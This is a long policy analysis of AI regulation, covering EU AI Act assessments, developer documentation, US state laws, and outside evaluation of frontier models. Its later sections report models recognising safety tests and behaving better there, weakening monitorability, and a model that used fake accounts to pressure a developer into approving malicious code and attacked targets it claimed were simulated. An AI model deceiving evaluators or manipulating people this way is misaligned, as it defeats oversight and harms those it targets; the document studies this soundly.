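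An employer that turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool itself, without a recruitment-software company, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to do the conformity assessment. Under the amended Article 25(2), the chatbot's maker must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A line in the terms of use could be enough, and the employer would then have to do the assessment without a right to the maker's help.

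### When the model is updated

Model providers release new versions often and eventually withdraw old ones. Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the hiring tool a year after the first sale. The supplier must update its documentation, but nobody needs to reassess the new model before release. When the toolmaker reruns its 1,000 pairs, the tool shortlists 310 men and 220 women. The gap has grown from 30 to 90, although the toolmaker has not changed its own code.

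Whether this update is a substantial modification depends partly on the toolmaker's first assessment. If the toolmaker planned for new model versions there, and specified which tests each would have to pass and by what margin, an update that passes should not require a new assessment. This update would not meet any sensible margin. The toolmaker could keep using the old version while it fixed the problem. If it switched anyway, it would have to repeat the whole assessment and might well conclude that the tool no longer met the requirements.

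All of this assumes that the toolmaker knows about the update. If the supplier changes the model without notice, a tool that has passed its assessment could start behaving differently while still carrying the CE mark. Toolmakers can protect themselves by paying for access to a fixed version of the model and by getting a contractual right to a period in which both the old and new versions are available.

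Updates also affect tools already on the market. Under Article 111 of the amended Act, a system on sale before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private recruitment-software company therefore has a reason to launch early. However, the exemption may not last long, because replacing the language model that does the ranking looks like a significant design change. The toolmaker could be forced to replace the model if its supplier retires it.

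### When the model's provider also makes the system

The Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a model when the same company or corporate group developed both. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever developed the model.

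In November 2025, the Commission proposed that it would carry out conformity assessments for some of these systems before sale. The final law kept this in a changed form. Under the new Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for assessing and testing the high-risk systems it supervises if Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and it can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The company applying for the assessment pays for it.

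This covers very few systems, mainly biometric ones whose providers have not fully applied harmonised standards. Regulated products, the largest group that needs notified bodies, are among the exceptions for companies that build on their own models. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can need a notified body, as Recital 43 of the Omnibus confirms. If OpenAI or Google sold a hiring tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the company would still do the conformity assessment itself.

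| Product | Who assesses it before sale | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|
| GPAI model sold on its own | No conformity assessment | AI Office |
| Hiring tool built on another company's model | The toolmaker | National authority |
| Hiring tool from the model's own provider | That provider | AI Office |
| Face-identification system on another company's model, standards not fully applied | A notified body | National authority |
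| Face-identification system from the model's own provider, standards not fully applied | A notified body acting for the Commission | AI Office |

The table leaves out systems for police and border authorities and those built into very large online platforms. A notified body that assesses a face-identification system can examine the model inside it, so an outsider could in principle inspect a GPAI model before the system's release, though only as a component of that system. If the system's provider rents the model from another company, it cannot hand over the parameters unless that company agrees.

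### Assessing uses or assessing models

The main argument for assessing uses is that the same fault can be harmless in one product and serious in another. A date invented by a model is a nuisance in a birthday poem but dangerous in a summary of someone's medical history. Galisai (2026) argues that AI is usually a component of a larger system of people and machines, so general standards should set out the process and the evidence required, while each sector sets its own thresholds. For the hiring tool, a recruitment standard, rather than the toolmaker, would then specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

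A system's behaviour also depends on its setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have its model Claude run a small vending business. With better models and a second AI agent as "CEO", the system did much better in Anthropic's offices than in the first attempt. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Testing the complete system in one office did not predict this, and testing the model alone probably would not have either.

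But assessing AI systems by their use misses dangers such as help with a cyberattack, which may involve no high-risk system and so no system provider to assess it. Only the model's provider can test for these abilities before release and address them. The Act therefore requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to evaluate their models and reduce the risks, though they don't have to obtain a certificate.

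Checking the model as well may be worthwhile even for ordinary faults. If 500 toolmakers build on one model that scores women's CVs too low, each has to discover the bias separately, with less access to the model than the provider has, and some will miss it. The provider could test for the bias once and correct it in training, which most toolmakers can't do. Toolmakers would still need to run their own tests, because a tool can introduce its own bias, but they would start with a less biased model.

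Extending Article 43 to models would still be difficult. A notified body needs a fixed requirement to check against, and there is no agreed level of, say, biological knowledge at which a model becomes unfit for sale. Galisai lists immature evaluation methods among the obstacles to AI standards, along with systems that respond differently to the same input and change over their lifetimes. A certificate issued today would mostly confirm that the provider had followed its own procedures. That has some value, but customers might take it to mean the model was safe.

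AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, pose problems for both approaches. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. A general office agent with no listed use needs no conformity assessment, and neither does the model inside it. They also argue that the Act assumes a product has clear limits and fairly stable risks once it is on sale. An agent may lack both, because a customer can connect it to a payroll database or a company bank account months after its provider finished testing.

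## What developers must document and publish

No outside body certifies a GPAI model before release, so regulators and customers rely heavily on the developer's documentation. In the EU, most of this documentation goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. California and New York make developers publish most of theirs, but require much less technical detail.

### The technical file for authorities

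Article 53 of the AI Act requires GPAI providers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, unless they qualify for the open-model exemption. Providers have to share this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and the recipient must keep it confidential.

The *Annex XI* page from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, reproduces the minimum contents of the documentation. The provider must list basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must describe how it trained the model and why it made its main design choices. It must also state where the data came from, how much it used, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. Finally, it must record the training time, compute and energy used, though it can estimate the energy from the compute.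 The level of detail can vary with the model's size and risk.

The file must also include the results of the provider's own evaluations. Annex XI details this requirement only for models in the systemic-risk tier. Providers of these models must describe their test criteria, metrics and method for finding the model's limitations. They must also describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

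### Information for companies that build on the model

The recruitment-software company from the earlier example gets a shorter set of information, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists. Like the technical file, this set covers basic facts about the model and the type and origin of the data. It also includes practical details for building on the model, such as how it connects to other software and the maximum length of its inputs and outputs. It leaves out compute, energy and the reasons for design choices.

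Annex XII has no item for test results or known weaknesses, which are probably what the toolmaker most wants to know. But Article 53 also requires the information to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. A toolmaker that has to test for sex discrimination could cite this requirement to ask what the provider already knows about how the model treats male and female names. The provider can still withhold trade secrets.

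AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also requires signatories to publish contact details for such requests and to answer builders within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories can record all of this in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream builders. Providers give builders the items marked for them without being asked. The AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what they strictly need.

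The three readers often get the same fact at different levels of precision. For the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the form would produce these entries:

| Item | AI Office | National authority | Downstream builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.0 × 10^11 | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^13 | Not supplied |
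| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Not supplied |
| Steps taken to find bias in the data | Described | Described | Not supplied |

The missing compute figure could cause trouble for a company that wants to modify the model, because the lower default threshold in the Commission's one-third rule applies if the company can't estimate the figure. The company would have to ask the original provider for it, and could argue that it needs the figure to work out its legal position.

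The form's recommended lengths for written answers add up to about 3,000 words, including 400 on the training process and 200 on detecting bias. An official reading it would learn roughly how the provider made the model, but would need to request more information to check any of the answers.

A signatory must have the information ready when it places the model on the market. It must also update the documentation for new versions and keep the old editions until ten years after release. Article 53 itself sets no retention period.

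### The copyright policy

Every GPAI provider, including those with open models, needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect copyright owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. Article 53 doesn't require the provider to publish the policy.

The Code's copyright chapter makes the policy more specific, as Kyrychenko and colleagues describe. When collecting web pages, signatories must not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers, and must avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. They have to take steps against infringing output, and give copyright owners a contact and a way to complain. However, the Code doesn't specify what a provider must do with the data if a complaint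 is justified. Removing a book's influence from a trained model is much harder than removing the book from a dataset.

### The public summary of training content

The summary of training content is the only document that the EU requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish. Providers complete the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before they place a model on the market. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. According to the Commission, a provider that trains its model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data would change the summary significantly. The template has a field for links to earlier versions.

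The summary covers every stage of training. It has a section of general information, a list of data sources, and a section on how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the amount of detail depends on the source:

- For large public datasets, the provider names each one.
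- For data licensed from copyright owners, it discloses little, because the owners already know about the deal.
- It names other private datasets only if they are publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- For scraped web pages, it describes its crawlers and the period of collection, and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
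- For user data, it gives minimal information about what it collected through its products.
- For synthetic data, it names the GPAI models that generated the data if they are on the market.

The last item could reveal distillation. The provider of the 30-billion-parameter student model in the earlier example would have to name the much larger model whose output it used.

The list of domains is less helpful to small copyright owners. If a crawler scraped two million domains, the provider would list 200,000 of them. A photographer with a small portfolio site would probably not find it there, even if the provider had used every picture. The Commission recommends that providers tell people on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. Providers also do not have to disclose individual works or the exact mix of their data. The AI Office can check that a provider has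 completed the template correctly, but it will not check the training data work by work.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many of them had released updated models in the six months since the template appeared. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, so this mainly shows what providers did when there was no penalty.

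Blankvoort and colleagues also built a scoring method with 242 measures and applied it to the five summaries. It separates transparency, which includes whether the information is clear and complete, from usefulness, which is whether someone could act on it. Of the measures, 46 cover scraped data and 14 cover user data. Five summaries are too few to show much about the industry. Anyone scoring from outside can also see when a provider has left a field blank, but usually can't tell whether a completed field is true.

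Blankvoort and colleagues had reason to expect weak documents because, in an earlier survey they cite, only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had a model card. A model card is the usual short description of what a model is and how it was made.

### The Safety and Security Framework

Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must also assess and reduce those models' risks. Under the Code, they document this work in a Framework, which sets out the provider's general approach, and a Model Report, which explains how the provider applied that approach to a particular model.

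The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the Framework to define the company's risk tiers and explain how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For example, a company might set one tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It would then have to describe the safeguards needed at that tier and estimate when it will build a model that reaches that tier. The Framework also sets "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute, that prompt quick extra tests, and covers whether governments have any influence over the decision to release.

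The company must also name who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the whole process works. A company can satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, so that they aren't checking their own work.

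The company must finish its Framework, including internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and plans to release the model on 1 June, its Framework is due by 1 March. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company must then review the Framework at least every 12 months. Each review must cover whether the company followed its own rules, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

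### The Model Report

In its Model Report, a company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has left. It must also state what would undermine this justification. For instance, if a company argues that its model is safe because only vetted customers can use the biology features, a plan to open those features to everyone would be a reason to reconsider. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

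The company's report must include all test results that help explain the risks, and describe how the company ran and scored each test. It must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks at full ability. For each relevant test, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These examples let officials check, for instance, whether a failed answer on a biology test was nearly right. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

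The company must include a specification of how it intends the model to behave. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, this covers the principles the model should follow, how it should prioritise conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents. The Code also requires the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

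The company must send the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model, which is 1 June in the example, and it doesn't have to wait for a reply. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, by 22 June in the example, as long as it sends an interim version with the main justification without delay. The Office may therefore not receive most of the evidence until the public has been using the model for three weeks.

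A company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds. Possible grounds include a serious incident, new tools for the model, a change in how people use it, or a better testing method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company is changing the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and report before releasing the change. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless their abilities haven't changed, the company is about to release a more capable one, or they qualify as no less safe than an accepted reference model. The company must keep detailed records of its tests and safety measures for at least ten years after release.

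Signatories publish only summaries of the Framework and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) provides some evidence of how developers' reporting compares with these standards. It compares what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, reported about their tests of one model each. It covers elicitation, the effort to bring out everything a model can do by giving it more computing time, better tools or further training. A test with poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so readers need to know what the developer tried. One entry, for example, notes that a developer varied the computing time in its cyber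 tests. Meta and DeepSeek haven't signed the Code, so gaps in their reporting don't breach a commitment to it. The comparison also dates from November 2025, before the AI Office had any enforcement powers.

### California's framework and transparency report

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. These include how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

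The framework covers a narrower set of dangers than the EU's. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. In the EU, signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights and public health when they decide which systemic risks to assess.

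The second document California requires is a transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A developer below the revenue threshold has to give only seven facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in the model card or system card that many already publish.

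Developers can redact parts of either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

A developer with models in both the EU and the United States can reuse much of its compliance work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary company, drawing mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53.

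### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use its best model internally for months before selling it, for instance to write code or help train the next model. A report due at release would miss this period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the Office. They are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

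The wording "any assessment" may leave a gap, because a developer that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise. A large developer must still explain in its published framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and must then do what it said, which partly closes the gap.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act will require almost the same documents from 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact.

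The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law in a few ways. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten subjects, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how it approaches them. A developer needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. That office can also make rules requiring further reports or publications, so New York's duties could grow without a new statute. The periods for publishing changes and keeping unredacted documents are the same as in California.

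### What a self-declaration is worth

All these documents are open to the criticism that developers write them about themselves. A developer chooses the tests, decides what level of risk is acceptable and describes the results. Blankvoort and colleagues warn that providers may complete the training summary in bad faith or deliberately make it obscure, and the same could happen with a safety framework.

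Developers can now face legal consequences for making false statements or breaking their published safety commitments. Before California and New York passed their laws, a company that quietly dropped a safety promise risked little more than bad publicity. California's legislature acknowledged that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported enough. SB 53 legally requires developers to follow their frameworks and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A breach can lead to a civil penalty, which the Attorney General enforces (Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025)). New York's law also makes failure to follow the framework a punishable violation.

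Promises in a published framework are easiest to enforce when they are specific. If a company commits to running a particular biology test before every release, a missing test is easy to prove, whereas almost anything might satisfy a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Developers therefore have a reason to write vaguely, and a more careful company that makes specific promises may expose itself to more legal risk. New York's requirement for detail could reduce this problem.

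Both state laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, such as an honest mistake about a model's abilities. A developer can also weaken its framework. Because it has 30 days to publish the change, it might be able to release a model under the looser rules before the public learns of them, although its transparency report would still have to summarise the steps it took.

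The EU's Model Report gives officials more information, since they can compare the developer's claims with actual test output. But reviewing the reports requires staff. In a statement included in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers, yet they still called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

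The threat of a penalty should make developers more careful about factual claims, such as which tests they ran and when. It does much less to improve the documents' main judgement, that a model's risks are acceptable, because experts can honestly disagree about that and a developer can be wrong without lying.

### Who sees what

For the EU, the table covers providers that have signed the Code and have no open-model exemption. "Summary only" means that signatories publish a shortened version where systemic risk makes publication necessary.

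| Document | Public | Downstream builder | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file | No | No | On request |
| EU information for builders | Only if the provider chooses | Yes | On request |
| EU copyright policy | Only if the provider chooses | Only if the provider chooses | On request |
| EU training-content summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Safety and Security Framework | Summary only | Summary only | Full version |
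| EU Model Report | Summary only | Summary only | Full version, except for national-security redactions |
| State frontier AI framework | Yes, with redactions | Same as public | Published version |
| State transparency report | Yes, with redactions | Same as public | Published version |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | No | No | Yes |

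## Evaluation and audit by outside parties

Developers write their own safety documents, so it matters whether anyone outside the company checks them. "Third-party assessment" can refer to three different jobs.

A capability tester examines the model. The tester might give it laboratory problems to see whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, or ask it to break into a practice computer network. A risk reviewer examines the developer's argument that the model is safe enough, and may never use the model. A compliance auditor compares what the developer did with what it promised to do. If the developer promised in its framework to run a biology test before every release, the auditor looks for the test records and checks the dates.

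A good result in one of these is weak evidence about the others. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework even though the tests were too easy to reveal anything. A tester could find a dangerous ability in a model and never learn whether the company applied the safeguards it had promised.

### The EU's requirements

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. The provider's own staff can do all of this. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as an option.

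The Code of Practice goes further and, with two exceptions, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to doing their own tests. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an accepted reference model. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

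The second exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. In its Model Report to the AI Office, the company must justify not using outside evaluators, which is the main protection against such abuse.

Under the Code, a qualified evaluator has expertise in the relevant danger, experience testing models and suitable information security. The company must provide enough access, information and time, and the Code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model due for release on 1 June 2027, outside testers would need access by early May, and a public call for evaluators would have to open by early April. The company can't store or analyse the testers' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train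 the model on the test questions.

These are capability tests. The Code does not require an outside compliance audit, and the person who checks that a company's risk management works can be an employee.

### State audits and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois was the first state to require them.

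The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The maximum civil penalty under the law is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audit and safety framework duties start a year later. No developer has to undergo a state-mandated audit before 2028. By then Congress may have overridden some state AI laws, as a draft federal bill proposes.

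The White House accord sets much earlier dates. Its six signatories are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a month before the deadline for the internal standards that the auditors would presumably check.

It is also unclear what kind of work would satisfy the promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". On that reading, a company might keep the promise by hiring capability testers who never check whether it followed its own rules.

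| Instrument | Must an outsider be involved? | Main subject of the outside work | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No | None required | Duties since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | The model | In use now |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, but large developers must disclose any involvement | None required | 2026 in California, 2027 in New York |
| Illinois law | Yes, every year | The developer's compliance | From 1 January 2028 |
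| White House accord | Yes, but without legal force | Not clearly defined | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

None of these instruments clearly requires an outsider to review the developer's whole argument that its risks are acceptable. Anthropic has voluntarily invited METR to conduct such a review.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. One part covered misalignment, which is when a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report in February.

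Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown to Anthropic and present across most situations. For this, Anthropic relies on four kinds of evidence:

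- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- an analysis of how it trained these particular models
- its own tests of their alignment

Anthropic also argues that its safeguards, including monitoring what models do inside the company, would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. These arguments partly back each other up, because if a model can't cause a catastrophe unnoticed, it matters less whether its aims are good or the monitoring works.

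Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

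METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

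A reviewer can accept the rating and still reject much of the case for it. If a developer argues that a model is safe because its safeguards are good and because the model can't get around them, a reviewer who thinks the safeguards are poor can still agree that the model is safe for now. But that judgement holds only until models can get around the safeguards, and AI models are improving quickly. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about their successors.

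### Access and redaction

In the October review, METR could not investigate much beyond what Anthropic had written for it. Under terms Anthropic has since announced, six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has also given up its veto over what they publish. It can still require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

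On 5 November METR published two assessments based on extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, but readers have to take more of METR's reasoning on trust than they did for the October review, even though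 METR saw far more this time.

### Independence and qualifications

Readers can rely on a reviewer's findings only if the reviewer is independent. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls short of a stricter standard. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client company would normally have a conflict of interest.

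Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is weak on the question of authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Few people know how to evaluate frontier models, and many of them learned by working at or near the companies that build them. A stricter rule on reviewers' social ties to these companies might exclude those people and leave reviewers who are independent but miss important problems.

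Accreditation could help the public judge who is competent, but evaluators of frontier models have no established accreditation system like the one for notified bodies. Under the Code, the company decides whether its evaluator is qualified, though the AI Office can ask questions about that decision. Evaluators have no licence that could be revoked for careless work, though they might lose future clients.

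Such a system would be difficult to set up now, because an accrediting body needs agreed methods to judge evaluators against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside groups but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Compliance audits are less affected, because an auditor can often tell from a company's records whether it ran a promised test.

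### Models that recognise tests

Testers need a model to behave in a test as it would in ordinary use. If the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than usual.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. On 2 December, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI agents were weakening, some faster than they had expected. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's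 *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it normally would, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were worthless. But suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 scenarios, only the other 40 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing none is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the model never suspected a test, the same 1,000 scenarios would produce about ten cases of misbehaviour.

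During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Later models behaved better in tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

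Evaluation awareness can also make bad results look less serious than they are. If a model attacks someone it believes to be simulated, its developer might argue that it would never attack a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation to examine this explanation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

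Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested, though misbehaviour is still informative. Signatories to the Code are asked to minimise the risk of models deceiving their evaluators, but nobody yet has a dependable way to do this.

### Errors that outsiders have found

Despite these weaknesses, outside reviewers have found problems that developers had not reported. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, an error that matters more in a small survey. It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

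METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A miscounted survey answer is a small mistake, but one that authors often miss in their own work. The later finding about weak monitoring was more important, because nobody could have made it from the public report alone. In both cases METR was useful because it could read unpublished material and publish criticism, even though it was not accredited and Anthropic controlled its access.

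A company could still advertise the reviewer's agreement and leave out the criticism. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with the "low" rating would have a much too favourable view of Anthropic's evidence. Publishing the full review reduces this risk, but a short summary will usually reach more people.

Voluntary review also depends on companies agreeing to take part, and a developer with more to hide can decline. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside those companies.

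## Notification and registration

A regulator has to know which models exist and who makes them before it can supervise anyone. Unlike METR, it can't rely on invitations. The EU requires a notice for each model in the systemic-risk tier. New York will soon require a filing from each large developer, while California has no equivalent.

### When a provider must notify the Commission

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure for the systemic-risk tier. At present, only two things trigger a notice: using more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or modifying someone else's systemic-risk model enough to become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first.

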